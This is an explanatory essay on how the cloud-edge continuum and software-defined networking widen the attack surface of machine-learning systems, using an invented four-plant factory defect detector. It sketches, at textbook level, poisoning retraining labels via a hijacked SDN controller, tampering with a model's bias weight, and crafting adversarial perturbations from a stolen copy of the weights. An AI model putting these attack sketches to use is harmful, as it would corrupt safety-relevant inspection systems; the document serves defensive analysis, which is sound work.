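# How the cloud continuum and software-defined networking expose systems that contain machine learning

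## The cloud continuum, software-defined networks and machine-learning components

Many programs that contain machine learning no longer run on a single computer. For example, a camera takes a picture, a small server nearby runs the model on it, and a data centre hundreds of kilometres away trains the model's next version. This spread of machines is called the cloud continuum. A software-defined network, which central software can reprogram, connects them. Each extra machine or link adds to the system's attack surface, which is the set of places where an outsider might put data in, take data out or change something.

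*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory inspection system for disposable gas lighters. High-resolution cameras photograph the lighters on the production line, and a neural network detects misaligned parts, cracks and assembly faults as the lighters pass.

The next example is a somewhat larger company with four plants. The company and the figures given for it below are invented. Each plant has ten cameras and one edge server that detects defects in their pictures. A cloud service retrains the model on pictures from all four plants, and one controller, a program that sets the rules for many network switches, controls the network between them.

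### Cloud, edge, fog and continuum

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines cloud computing as on-demand network access to a "shared pool of configurable resources" that takes little time or effort to set up (quoted in *Towards a Cloud Fog Edge System for Smart Building*, 2026). In practice, a customer rents servers and storage in someone else's data centre. Edge computing processes data on a machine close to where the data are produced. According to *Orchestration in the Cloud-to-Things Compute Continuum* (2023), that machine is often only one or a few network hops from the device, or inside the device itself.

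Fog computing uses machines located between smart end-devices and central cloud services. *Fog Computing Conceptual Model* (Iorga, Feldman and colleagues, 2018), written for NIST, places fog nodes there and adds that a system can do without them. It also notes that no consensus existed on how fog and edge differ. It uses "edge" for the layer of end-devices and users, but other writers also put gateways and small data centres at the edge, and many people use "fog" and "edge" interchangeably. For the four plants, an edge node is a computer near the place where data arise, such as a factory server or a computer at a cell-tower site.

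The cloud continuum is computing spread over devices, edge servers and cloud data centres and run as one system, so that work can move between them. This movement distinguishes it from a mere collection of edge servers and a cloud account. *Edge to Cloud Tools* (2023) quotes a shorter definition, "an extension of the traditional Cloud towards multiple entities", with edge, fog and connected devices as the examples. *Cloud Continuum* (Moreschini, Pecorelli and colleagues, 2022) surveys the literature because studies described the idea in contrasting ways, and merges the common parts into a new definition. Synonyms include "cloud-edge continuum" and "cloud-to-things continuum". The European Union uses "computing continuum" in a call for security research, CORDIS's *Secure Computing Continuum (IoT, Edge, Cloud, Dataspaces)*, which seeks automated ways to detect and stop attacks across all the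 layers at once.

How far apart the layers are can be put in numbers. Belcastro, Marozzo and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Edge-Cloud Continuum*, give these rough ranges:

| Layer | Typical site | Distance from the data | Delay | Shared with other customers | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Camera, sensor, phone | 0 | Under 1 ms | No | Very high |
| On-premise | Small server in a factory or stadium | Under 1 km | 1 ms | No | High |
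| Far edge | Mobile-phone tower, shopping area | 1–100 km | 2–5 ms | Yes | High to medium |
| Near edge | Regional mini data centre | 100–1,000 km | 10–20 ms | Yes | Medium to low |
| Cloud | Large data centre | Over 1,000 km | Over 20 ms | Yes | Low |

### Why work moves outward

Delay is the usual reason, and some of it comes from distance. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a request to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and its answer spend about ten milliseconds in the cable alone. Real delays are longer and less regular. *CES* (2026), which presents a simulator for such systems, notes that task dispatching and the uneven sharing of network links strongly influence queues and the slowest responses, and that widely used simulators often leave both out.

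Suppose a faulty part in one of the four plants has to leave the belt within 50 milliseconds of being photographed, and the model takes 30 milliseconds. Sending the data to a distant cloud would use up the remaining 20 milliseconds, while sending it to the server in the building takes about one.

Bandwidth is the next constraint. If each camera takes five two-megabyte pictures a second, ten cameras produce 100 megabytes a second, or 800 megabits, which nearly fills a gigabit line. That is about 8.6 terabytes a day per plant, almost all of it pictures of good parts. An edge server can examine the pictures at the plant and send on only a small sample. *Internet of Everything in the 6G Era* (2026) makes the general point that computing near the data reduces backhaul traffic, which is the traffic on the lines from a local site to the core of the network.

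Privacy is another reason to process data at the edge. Pictures of a production line show what a company makes and how well it makes it, and they stay on the company's own hardware if the edge server handles them. Farther from the site, the company shares machines with other customers, and its data may be stored in another jurisdiction. Edge nodes also keep working when the connection to the cloud fails.

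Small devices lack capacity. Belcastro and colleagues describe the conventional approach to machine learning on them as training a large model in the cloud and then compressing it to fit. Training on the device itself is much less common, which is why the four plants send pictures to the cloud and receive a new model back.

### The orchestrator

An orchestrator is software that assigns programs to machines and starts, moves and updates those programs. The programs are often packaged as containers, which share the host machine's operating-system kernel and therefore start quickly, even on modest hardware.

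The choices interact. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services*, point out that a placement that meets its delay target can become unsuitable when the load or the connection changes, and that a local adjustment can affect dependent services elsewhere. If the server in one plant breaks down, the orchestrator might start the detection program on another plant's server. Production continues, but a network that used to carry little traffic now has to carry 800 megabits of pictures per second.

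Orchestrators have recently begun to contain machine learning themselves. Wu and colleagues reviewed 39 studies in which language models take part in orchestration. In most of the designs, the model interprets a request or drafts a plan, while conventional software checks whether the plan is feasible and controls its execution. Some designs give the model a larger role, including one that generates security policies intended for direct enforcement. Wu and colleagues found only limited evidence from production-scale systems, so it is hard to know how well the checks work outside test environments.

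### One packet through a software-defined network

In a conventional network, every router has a control plane, which determines where packets should go, and a data plane, which moves them. To introduce a new policy, an operator has to configure the devices one at a time, often with manufacturer-specific commands. Software-defined networking (SDN) moves the control plane from the devices into a separate program, the controller, which keeps a map of the network and writes forwarding rules to many switches.

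Kreutz, Ramos and colleagues (2014), in *Software-Defined Networking*, complained that the industry had come to attach the label to anything involving software, and they set four conditions for the strict sense:

- The control and data planes are separate.
- Switches treat packets by flow, a flow being a sequence of packets between a source and a destination that all get the same treatment.
- The control logic sits in an external controller.
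- Applications running on top of the controller can program the network.

The best-known protocol for this is OpenFlow, which McKeown, Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2008 so that researchers could try out new ideas on campus networks. For example, suppose the invented company owns every switch between a plant and the cloud service, and the plant's edge server opens a new connection to upload some pictures.

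The first packet arrives at the nearest switch, which compares the packet's header with the switch's flow table. Each entry in the table has a pattern, an action and some counters. In the original design, the pattern covered ten header fields, including the port the packet arrived on, the source and destination addresses and the TCP port numbers, with wildcards for any field that did not matter. The three basic actions were to forward the packet through a given port, send it to the controller, or drop it.

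No entry matches the new connection, so the switch sends the packet to the controller over a secure channel, under the Open Networking Foundation's *OpenFlow Switch Specification Version 1.0.0* (2013). The controller consults its map and the operator's policy, selects a path, and adds an entry for this flow to every switch along it. The upload's later packets match these entries, so the switches forward them at full hardware speed without involving the controller. Counters record how many packets and bytes have passed and how long ago the last packet did, which helps to remove entries for connections that have ended.

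McKeown and colleagues expected doubts about whether one controller could keep up. They cited preliminary results from Ethane, a forerunner of OpenFlow, which suggested that a cheap desktop PC could process more than 10,000 new flows a second, enough for a large campus. An operator can also have the controller install rules in advance, so that a flow's first packet already has a matching entry. Although control is logically centralized, Kreutz and colleagues stress that production networks spread the controller over several machines, for speed and to survive failures.

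Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues (2015) set out the standard names for the parts of this arrangement in *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*, written for the Internet Research Task Force. The application plane holds the programs that define how the network should behave, such as one that gives picture uploads low priority during working hours. The control plane turns these definitions into forwarding decisions, and the data plane, which they prefer to call the "forwarding plane", carries them out. Applications communicate with the controller through its northbound interface, and the controller programs the switches through its southbound interface, such as OpenFlow. The interfaces are named for their positions in diagrams, which usually show the applications at the top and the switches at the bottom. Usage varies slightly here as well. Kreutz and colleagues put the applications in a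 "management plane", a name that Haleplidis and colleagues keep for the monitoring and configuration of devices.

### SD-WAN

Few companies own the lines between their sites. Those that rent them can use a software-defined wide-area network (SD-WAN), a centrally managed network that links a company's sites over the internet or leased lines. The standard MEF 70, from the industry association MEF (2019), describes a service that uses policies to determine how each application's flows travel over several underlying networks, regardless of technology or provider. For example, a policy might send video calls over the leased line and backups over a cheap broadband connection.

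An SD-WAN controller configures only the equipment at the company's own sites, where the tunnels between those sites begin and end, whereas the controller in the packet's story above wrote a rule into every switch on the path. The internet providers' routers between the sites still choose routes using their own protocols. This fits what Kreutz and colleagues call "overlay SDN", a hybrid that leaves the underlying network unchanged. Manufacturers also tend to use proprietary protocols between the controller and the site equipment, whereas strict SDN uses an open one. The invented company would most likely run an SD-WAN between its plants and use strict SDN, if at all, inside them.

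### What crosses the boundary of a machine-learning component

A machine-learning component is the part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. At its heart is a model, which one can write as a function *f* with a large set of adjustable numbers *w*, the weights. Given a picture *x*, the model computes an output *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*), such as "defective, 97 per cent". Training starts from *n* examples, each a picture *x*<sub>*i*</sub> with its correct answer *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, and adjusts the weights to make the average error small:

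minimise over *w*: (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *L* measures how wrong an answer is. Nobody sets the weights by hand. An engineer who inspects them can rarely tell how the model will treat a new picture, so tampering is hard to spot by looking.

Security depends on what enters and leaves the machine-learning component. Training data enter first, and updates follow as fresh examples or replacement weights. The weights leave the place of training whenever someone copies the model to the machine that will run it. Once in service, the model receives inputs and returns outputs, thousands of times an hour in a factory. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on such systems, also count the surrounding software and the processes for training, testing and deployment as components. They add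 that the effect of an attack may depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure as well as in the model.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately changed slightly, from *x* to *x* + *δ*, so that a model whose weights are intact gives a wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues mention a well-known case in which a vision model classified altered images of stop signs as speed-limit signs.

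Poisoning means corrupting the data or updates a model learns from, so that training produces bad weights. If an attacker labels pictures of cracked parts as sound, the retrained model may accept parts with similar cracks, with no further effort from the attacker.

### The links between the four plants

With these terms it is possible to list what travels where in the invented company.

| Link | What crosses it |
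|---|---|
| Camera and edge server | Pictures, which are the model's inputs; in the other direction, camera settings and software updates |
| Edge server and sorting machinery | The model's outputs, "sound" or "defective" |
| Edge server and cloud service | Sampled pictures with labels from human inspectors; in the other direction, new weights |
| Edge server and orchestrator | Reports on load and faults; in the other direction, commands to start, stop, move or update programs |
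| Network equipment and controller | Requests about unknown flows, and telemetry (measurements that network equipment reports about itself and its traffic); in the other direction, forwarding rules |
| Plant and plant | Normally nothing; pictures and outputs when one plant's server stands in for another's |

A plant that runs day and night takes 4.3 million pictures in 24 hours. If it sends 2,000 of them (four gigabytes) to the cloud service, only about one in two thousand of its pictures can influence the next version of the model. The new weights then go to all four plants, so an inspector's wrong label in one plant can affect what the other three let through. The controller stores neither pictures nor weights, but its rules help determine the route both take.

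## What it means for an architecture to enlarge the attack surface

NIST's glossary defines an attack surface as all the points on a system's boundary where an attacker might "try to enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" it. Because the definition only requires that an attacker might try, a point belongs to the attack surface even if every attempt there fails.

This makes attack surface different from vulnerability, threat and risk. Suppose a camera in one of the four plants accepts software updates over the network. The port where it listens for updates is part of the attack surface. If the camera installs updates without checking who sent them, it has a vulnerability, which is a weakness an attacker could use. A threat is someone or something that might use the weakness, such as a criminal group that scans the internet for cameras of this model. Risk combines how likely harm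 is with how bad it would be.

A system with a large attack surface may have few vulnerabilities, but an attacker can probably exploit those it has with less effort and do more damage with them (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007, *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*).

### Three senses of "new"

The claim that edge computing or SDN creates "new attacks" can mean different things. One is a new point of entry. Visitors and cleaners can touch an edge server in a factory cabinet, which is seldom true of a server in a data centre. Another is a new route to an old target. An intruder can now reach the company's cloud database with a password stored on an edge server. A third is a new consequence of an old kind of intrusion. Someone who steals an administrator's password could now make the defect detector accept cracked parts.

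Each needs a different remedy. The company can lock the cabinet and limit what the edge server's password gives access to, but neither measure helps it notice that the detector has started to pass bad parts.

Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, focus mainly on new consequences. They argue that attackers are moving from conventional goals, such as gaining privileges on a machine, to manipulating the output of AI systems by slowing them down, flooding them with false alarms or making them less accurate. They add that this is often more practical than computing an adversarial example if the attacker already has access to the system.

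The incidents Smith and Ingram cite fit another sense better. In early 2024, investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where people share trained models. The files exploited a flaw to run an attacker's code on the machine that loaded them. In late 2022, a fake package that imitated part of the machine-learning library PyTorch collected usernames and files from the computers that installed it. The attackers used shared models and machine-learning libraries as new points of entry for the old aims of running code and stealing data. Smith and Ingram's examples of tampering with a model's weights come from research.

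### The argument in outline

The case that this architecture is worse than the sum of its parts has three premises and a conclusion:

- Distribution adds interfaces that outsiders can reach.
- Central control gives one program authority over many devices.
- A learned component usually returns an output, not an error, when its inputs or updates are false.
- Therefore, the combination permits attacks that no part permits alone.

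### Interfaces that outsiders can reach

HiPEAC's *Recommendations for Cybersecurity*, from a European network of computing researchers, describes the continuum as a particularly large attack surface because it joins so many devices, services and clouds. This is hard to dispute as a count of interfaces, but some interfaces also become less exposed. Edge servers let each of the four plants send only its small sample of pictures to the cloud instead of every picture, so someone tapping the line sees very few of them. But edge servers also add exposure, because the line now carries new weights to the plants and every factory holds a copy of the model.

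Separate machines are also easier to isolate. HiPEAC recommends that essential infrastructure include self-sufficient "archipelagos", such as local electricity grids that keep running when an attack disables the main one. But it notes that an intruder also has more places to hide and can move from one component to the next.

Suppose an attacker compromises each of the company's 40 cameras with probability 0.02 in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none is compromised is 0.98<sup>40</sup>, so the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup>, or about 55 per cent. Suppose instead that all 40 have the same flaw, that there is no other way in, and that the attacker finds the flaw with probability 0.02. The chance of any intrusion is then only 2 per cent, but an intrusion compromises all 40 cameras. The expected number of compromised cameras is 40 ×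 0.02 = 0.8 in both cases.

| Cameras compromised | Independent | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 55% | 2% |
| At least 3 | 4.6% | 2% |
| At least 4 | 0.8% | 2% |
| All 40 | Practically zero | 2% |

Which case is worse depends on what the attacker needs. One camera may be enough as a foothold, in which case 40 independent chances to compromise one are worse. The shared flaw is much worse if the attacker wants to stop production in all four plants, because that requires compromising many cameras at once.

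Real fleets fall between these extremes. *A Policy based Security Architecture for Software Defined Networks* (2018) notes that an attack on one manufacturer's network device often fails on another's. Buying from several manufacturers therefore moves a company towards the independent case, but also gives it more kinds of software to keep up to date.

### One program with authority over many devices

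*Software Security in Software-Defined Networking* (Diouf, Ouya and colleagues, 2025) reviews 122 studies of flaws in SDN software. According to the review, a compromise of the controller affects the whole network instead of one device because control is centralized. A single malicious application running on the controller can take over every switch. Someone who controls an ordinary computer on the network can also get data to the controller without breaking into it, by designing packets that match none of a switch's rules, which the switch then forwards to the controller.

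Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. Of the 122 studies, 98 ran real SDN software, and 19 reported that developers had confirmed or fixed the flaws or that the researchers had disclosed them responsibly. The review is good evidence that such attacks are possible, but operators can't use it to estimate how often the attacks happen.

Part of the problem is also older than SDN. Kreutz and colleagues list seven ways to attack a software-defined network and class only three as specific to SDN, including attacks on the controller and on its communication with the switches. The other four already existed in traditional networks. A traditional network may well have a management server that stores the passwords of all its routers, and an attacker who breaks into that server also gains control of many devices.

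Central control also helps defenders. *Security Evaluation in Software-Defined Networks* (2024) mentions the danger that one successful attack could affect the entire network, but also says that central control gives administrators an overall view and lets them make decisions faster. If a camera starts to behave strangely, an operator can cut it off with one new rule instead of logging in to several routers.

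*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the value of a network-wide view. Its system tests whether the information that reaches an SDN controller matches the actual state of the network. It relies on the same traffic being measurable at several points. The bytes that leave one end of a link should arrive at the other, and the traffic that enters a router should equal the traffic that leaves it. A broken counter on one router makes the figures disagree only around that router, while a false estimate in the controller of the traffic between two cities makes them disagree along the whole path.

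Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck for four weeks beside the controller of a large cloud provider's network, without letting it intervene. It raised no false alarms and caught the one known false input, which came from a software bug that doubled the traffic estimates in a copy of the database for most of three days. In simulations on the same network, it detected every case in which a bug had removed at least 5 per cent of the estimated traffic. It becomes more accurate as networks grow, because more links provide more comparisons.

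These tests used bugs and random errors, but an attacker can choose false values that agree with each other. Krentsel and colleagues prove that CrossCheck can repair corrupted counters on any single link if the traffic estimates and the other links' counters are correct. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who controls several routers.

### Outputs instead of errors

A payroll program that receives a word instead of a date will normally stop and report an error, but a neural network has no such check built in. It calculates a result from any picture of the right size, so a defect detector given a photograph of a cat might well label it "sound" with 91 per cent confidence. The network also still produces results if someone has replaced its weights.

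In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) asked the small language model that Apple ships on its devices 110 questions with a false premise, for example about a property of something that does not exist. The model answered 69 per cent of them with high confidence. They then tested whether a statistical classifier could separate the model's confident right answers from its confident wrong ones, using 15 visible features of its short answers, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. The classifier scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

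"Usually" is too strong for some models, however. On the same 110 questions, a comparable model from Mistral gave confident false answers only 7 per cent of the time, and one from Meta 13 per cent. In their test, Pandey and colleagues also cut the Apple model's confident false answers from 75 to 3 per cent by asking each question several times and withholding the answer when the replies disagreed. This required extra computation and left more questions unanswered. The check detects unstable answers, so it would probably miss a poisoned model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

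Ordinary code can also fail silently. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a system that combines several detectors of AI-generated images. Each detector originally returned 0.0 when it could not open a file, but 0.0 also meant "confidently real", so every unreadable image was counted as genuine. In nine of the eleven defects it reports, a failure looked like a normal value. Many of the mistakes were in the ordinary code around the models.

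Ordinary network software fails in the same way. Krentsel and colleagues studied the reports on all major outages in one large cloud network from 2019 to 2024 and found that false inputs to the controller had caused more than a third of the outages. In one case, an update left about a third of the available capacity off the controller's map. The controller calculated the best routes for this incomplete map, and the network became congested. Its checks missed the error because they only tested whether the map was empty or an entire region was missing.

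The difference is one of degree. Programmers can write a rule for what a valid date looks like, and engineers can write one that says bytes out should equal bytes in. Nobody can write an equally simple rule for what a picture of a part without defects looks like, which is why the company uses a learned detector. Other checks are still possible. *KinyaMed* (2026) reports a model that had lost its tokenizer, the program that turns text into the numbers a model takes as input. The model's probabilities still looked normal, and the fault was found only when someone checked how the input had been encoded. The company could likewise require a digital signature on every picture and every new set of weights, which would reveal changes made in transit but not a camera pointed at the wrong thing.

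### What the combination adds

The conclusion also assumes that the parts accept what other parts send them. If every plant checked every message perfectly, extra interfaces and central control would matter much less.

Suppose an intruder has taken over the network controller and wants cracked parts to pass inspection. The intruder writes rules that send the sampled pictures through another machine, changes some of their labels there from "defective" to "sound", and forwards the pictures to the cloud service. The service retrains the detector and sends the new weights to all four plants. This works only if the connection isn't protected against alteration and nobody notices the false labels before training.

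If the detector followed rules written by a programmer, changed labels would corrupt an archive but would not affect which parts pass. If each plant trained its own model on site, the labels would not travel between plant and cloud. The attack therefore depends on both machine learning and the split between plant and cloud. An intruder could change the same labels without the central controller, from a single router along the route, but the controller lets the intruder choose the route and reach all four plants at once.

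In this example, no part permits the attack alone, but the parts contribute in different ways. Some make the attack possible, while others make it easier or spread its effects. More generally, Diouf and colleagues describe a growing class of flaws in SDN software that arise from the way components interact, and note that tools which analyse one component at a time tend to miss them.

### Measuring the surface

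*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, an early proposal by Howard, Pincus and Wing, compares versions of a system by the number of openings they offer an attacker instead of the number of known bugs. Manadhata and colleagues object that a simple count treats every opening as equally important, even though a program that runs with full administrator rights is more useful to an attacker than one with few rights.

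They describe a system's attack surface as three sets: *M*, the methods (pieces of code) that receive data from outside or send it there; *C*, the channels, such as network connections; and *I*, the stored data that outsiders can also read or write, such as configuration files. Each item gets a ratio *r*, the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort needed to gain access. The measurement is a sum for each set:

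(Σ<sub>*m* in *M*</sub> *r*(*m*), Σ<sub>*c* in *C*</sub> *r*(*c*), Σ<sub>*d* in *I*</sub> *r*(*d*))

For example, suppose a camera's network port has damage 1 and effort 1, and the controller's administration port has damage 50 and effort 5. The controller's port then contributes 10, as much as ten camera ports. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

According to a formal result in Mobility Engineering's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System*, a larger attack surface gives the same attacker more potential attacks. The result does not show how many would succeed. The method also has two gaps that matter for a continuum. It leaves out side channels, such as the information that leaks through the timing of encrypted messages, and it adds up items one by one, so 40 cameras with a shared flaw get the same total as 40 cameras with unrelated flaws.

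### Risk that spreads between components

*Holistic Cyber Risk Assessment in the Cloud Continuum* (Gatti, Jorquera Valero and colleagues, 2025) argues that examining each component separately misses how an intrusion spreads. In its scenario, temperature sensors in Spanish university buildings send readings to an edge server, and a cloud cluster in Italy stores them. An attacker might use a badly secured sensor to reach the edge server, then exploit weaknesses there to reach the cloud.

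They score each known weakness as

*N* = weight × parent weight × risk amplifier

The amplifier measures how dangerous the weakness is, on a scale from 0 to 100. The weight, from 0 to 1, lets an organization give more importance to certain kinds of weakness, and the parent weight does the same for the machine or service that has the weakness. With an amplifier of 80 and a weight of 0.5, a weakness scores 36 on a server with a parent weight of 0.9 and 8 on a server with a parent weight of 0.2.

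The system also monitors each machine's processor, memory, programs and network traffic, and looks for weaknesses on neighbouring machines that might explain anything unusual. In one test, it had a flaw on record that could let an attacker extract data from a database, and it detected a moderate rise in outgoing traffic. Neither would have raised an alarm alone, but the combination led the system to report an information leak as the probable explanation. Gatti and colleagues assigned weaknesses and symptoms to five types of attack by hand, so the system is more a demonstration of the idea than a finished product.

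The formula for *N* passes on a machine's importance, but it doesn't include the probability that an intrusion moves from one machine to the next. Adding that probability can change the estimated risk considerably. Suppose each of the company's 40 cameras has a 0.02 probability of being compromised, and an intruder in a camera gets into the plant's edge server with probability 0.1. The chance of an intruder reaching an edge server through any given camera is then 0.2 per cent. If the cameras are independent, the chance that at least one of the four edge servers is compromised this way is 1 − 0.998<sup>40</sup>, or about 7.7 per cent, which an assessment of the edge servers alone would leave out.

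### Odin and CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard way to rate how severe a vulnerability is, from 0 to 10. Habib, Crandall and Doupé (2025), in *Revisiting SDN Resilience in Cloud and Enterprise Environments*, consider it too general for SDN, partly because it ignores whether an attack works on large networks or on several manufacturers' products. It also gives no score to defences. Their alternative, Odin, rates an attack or a defence on a list of criteria, gives 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for each, and adds up the results:

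| Score | Criteria | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack impact | 9 | 0–1 | Over 1–3.25 | Over 3.25–6.5 | Over 6.5–9 |
| Defence effectiveness | 7 | 0–0.75 | Over 0.75–2.5 | Over 2.5–5 | Over 5–7 |
| Resources needed | 4 | 0–0.5 | Over 0.5–1.5 | Over 1.5–3 | Over 3–4 |
| Visibility | 2 | 0–0.25 | Over 0.25–0.75 | Over 0.75–1.5 | Over 1.5–2 |

Habib and colleagues applied Odin to 20 case studies, each an attack paired with one or more defences. Their worked example is an attack that floods a controller's database with altered settings until legitimate programs can no longer use it. The attack gets 1 for correctness, because researchers had made it work on real controllers, 0.5 for scalability, 0.5 for working on two manufacturers' products, 1 for published attack code and 0.5 for complexity. It gets 0 for confidentiality and 0.25 each for integrity and availability.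 Its CVSS score of 7.5 adds 0.5, bringing the total to 4.5, or "High".

Only 1 of those 4.5 points comes from the harm done, counting the CVSS contribution. The other 3.5 mostly reflect how well researchers had tested the attack and how easily others could repeat it. An untested attack with the maximum for confidentiality, integrity, availability and severity could score as little as 4, less than the flood. The score could therefore easily mislead an operator who wants to know which attack would do the most harm.

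Habib and colleagues report that Odin's ratings match or exceed CVSS's in every case and take this as support for Odin. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because CVSS is itself one of Odin's nine criteria for attacks, and only 4 of the 21 attacks in the results table have a CVSS score marked as official. The researchers estimated most of the other scores themselves.

The "High" label also starts at different points, just above 3.25 out of 9 in Odin but at 7 out of 10 in CVSS. An attack in which a malicious application misuses a more privileged one scores 5 out of 9 in Odin, which is "High", and an estimated 5.4 out of 10 in CVSS, which is "Medium". These scores are 56 and 54 per cent of their respective maximums, so the ratings differ almost entirely because of the label thresholds.

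Odin also allows scores to change over time. Habib and colleagues lower the flood attack's Odin score partly because, they report, its CVSS score fell from 7.5 in 2018 to 5.0 in 2025. But the 2025 entry uses the notation of CVSS version 2, which is older than the version behind the 2018 entry, so the fall seems to come from the change of version rather than from the attack becoming less dangerous.

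The visibility score is the oddest part. It rises with publication in a leading venue, and then with citations, manufacturer warnings and media coverage. This is partly defensible, since attackers also read publications, and the top venue rating requires confirmed deployment or exploitation in real networks. But citations measure researchers' interest and accumulate with age, and a flaw that a criminal group has kept secret has none. Gatti and colleagues instead use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a given vulnerability. This is much more relevant to deciding what to repair. Odin keeps visibility separate from attack impact, though, so users can ignore the visibility score.

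### Harm to a model

None of these schemes directly measures what happens to a machine-learning component. Odin counts how many parts of the network an attack compromises, so rerouting the company's training pictures to change their labels might get the same rating as rerouting its e-mail. Gatti and colleagues' monitoring could detect the rerouting as unusual traffic, but a poisoned detector uses as much memory and processor time as a sound one. Manadhata and colleagues' estimates cover only technical damage, although they say their framework could also include business losses.

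A measure of harm to the model would have to start from the model's mistakes and their consequences. Suppose each picture shows a different part and one part in a thousand is faulty. At 4.3 million pictures per plant, the four plants photograph about 17,200 faulty parts a day. If poisoning raises the share the detector misses from 1 to 5 per cent, about 690 more faulty parts leave the plants every day. The same rise in a model that sorts holiday photographs would hardly matter, so the score cannot be calculated from the software alone.

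Average error rates can also hide the damage. *KinyaMed* describes an automatic check that certified a useless model, which had a recall of 97 per cent on one measure but found fewer than 1 per cent of the urgent cases. An attacker could make the detector miss one kind of crack and leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged.

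## Edge devices and shared AI services as points of entry

Anyone who gets into one of the four plants may be able to physically access its edge server. Few outsiders can physically access the hardware that runs the company's cloud services, but anyone on the internet can try to get into the services that the company has left exposed.

### What an attacker gains by holding a device

Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, an analysis from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, sort attackers by the access they have:

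| Profile | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| A1 | Choose the device's inputs and see its outputs |
| A2 | Control an application, driver or operating system on the device |
| A3 | Hold the device, read its storage, use its debug ports, measure its power use and radio emissions, and cause some faults |
| A4 | Open the chip in a laboratory and probe its circuits |

An attacker with a higher number does not always have all the powers of one with a lower number. For example, someone who steals a locked device doesn't automatically control its software, and malicious software can cause some faults without anyone touching the hardware.

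The simplest way for an attacker to read a model's weights from an edge device is to take out the drive and copy the file. If the file is encrypted, the attacker can try a debug port, which engineers use to inspect a device during development. The attacker can also try measuring a side channel, a physical effect such as power use or radio emission that varies with the numbers the chip is processing.

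Changes to the weights can be hard to notice. Suppose the detector gives each part a score *s* for evidence of a defect, converts it to a probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), and rejects every part above 50 per cent. One of the model's weights is a constant added as the last step in calculating *s*. If an intruder lowers this constant by 3, a part that used to get 90 per cent gets 31 per cent and passes. A badly broken part that used to get 99 per cent still gets 83 per cent and is rejected, so the detector seems to work. A digital signature on the weights would reveal the change, but only if the server checks the signature every time it loads the weights.

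Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and controls its hardware. An attacker who replaces it can also falsify what the device reports about its own condition. Disturbing the power supply at the right moment can help an attacker bypass software that protects the firmware.

Falsifying a sensor's input takes the least skill. An attacker can shine a lamp into the camera or put a photograph of a part without defects in front of it. Encryption and signatures don't prevent this, but the attack only affects that camera, and only while the lamp or photograph is there.

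### From one stolen copy to every plant

A thief who copies the model and returns the server may do more harm than one who tampers with it, because the copy can help the thief prepare attacks on the other servers.

Take a very simple detector whose score is a weighted sum of the brightness of each pixel, *s* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>. To make a cracked part look sound, the thief slightly darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. If no pixel may change by more than *ε*, the score falls by

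*ε* Σ |*w*<sub>*i*</sub>|

If an image has a million pixels and each weight has size 0.001, changing every pixel by 1 per cent of full brightness in the right direction lowers the detector's score by 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 10. This cuts the estimated probability that a part is defective from 99 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01. The thief does better because the weights show in which direction to change each pixel. A real neural network is more complicated than a sum, but the thief can calculate the best directions for a tiny change, apply it, and repeat.

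Without a copy of the model, an attacker would have to find these directions by submitting many pictures and studying the answers, which takes time and may leave traces in the logs. A thief with a copy can do this on their own computer and test the result before using it.

The altered picture then has to reach a real detector. In a factory, the thief could break into the link between camera and server, or print a faint pattern on the parts themselves. A printed pattern is harder to get right because it has to work from different angles and in different light. A successful pattern would work in all four plants, since they run the same model. Oesch and colleagues add that such examples are also likely to fool other models built for the same task, so training a replacement may not help much.

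They are even more worried that an attacker could use the firmware and communication protocols from a captured device to reach the other devices. The attacker could then make those devices' models fail only under particular conditions, such as when a part has one kind of crack.

Oesch and colleagues draw on earlier laboratory research for this chain of events and ran no experiments of their own. The real incident they cite happened in 2021, when intruders gained access to 150,000 live cameras belonging to customers of the security company Verkada, along with audio recordings, addresses and Wi-Fi credentials. Weak passwords, unencrypted customer data and poor network controls caused the breach. The intruders didn't have to steal a camera, and Oesch and colleagues report no attack on the models that ran on the cameras. For most companies with networked cameras, good passwords are therefore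 probably more urgent than protection against side channels.

### Protecting the weights on a device

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage, but the processor has to decrypt them to use them. An attacker who can read the memory or take measurements at that point may still recover them. A trusted execution environment, a region of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine, only partly prevents this.

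Some edge devices run their models on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a designer can configure after manufacture. Encrypting the configuration doesn't protect weights that the chip loads separately from external memory. An attack called Starbleed also broke the encryption itself on two families of Xilinx chips, using only access to the configuration interface.

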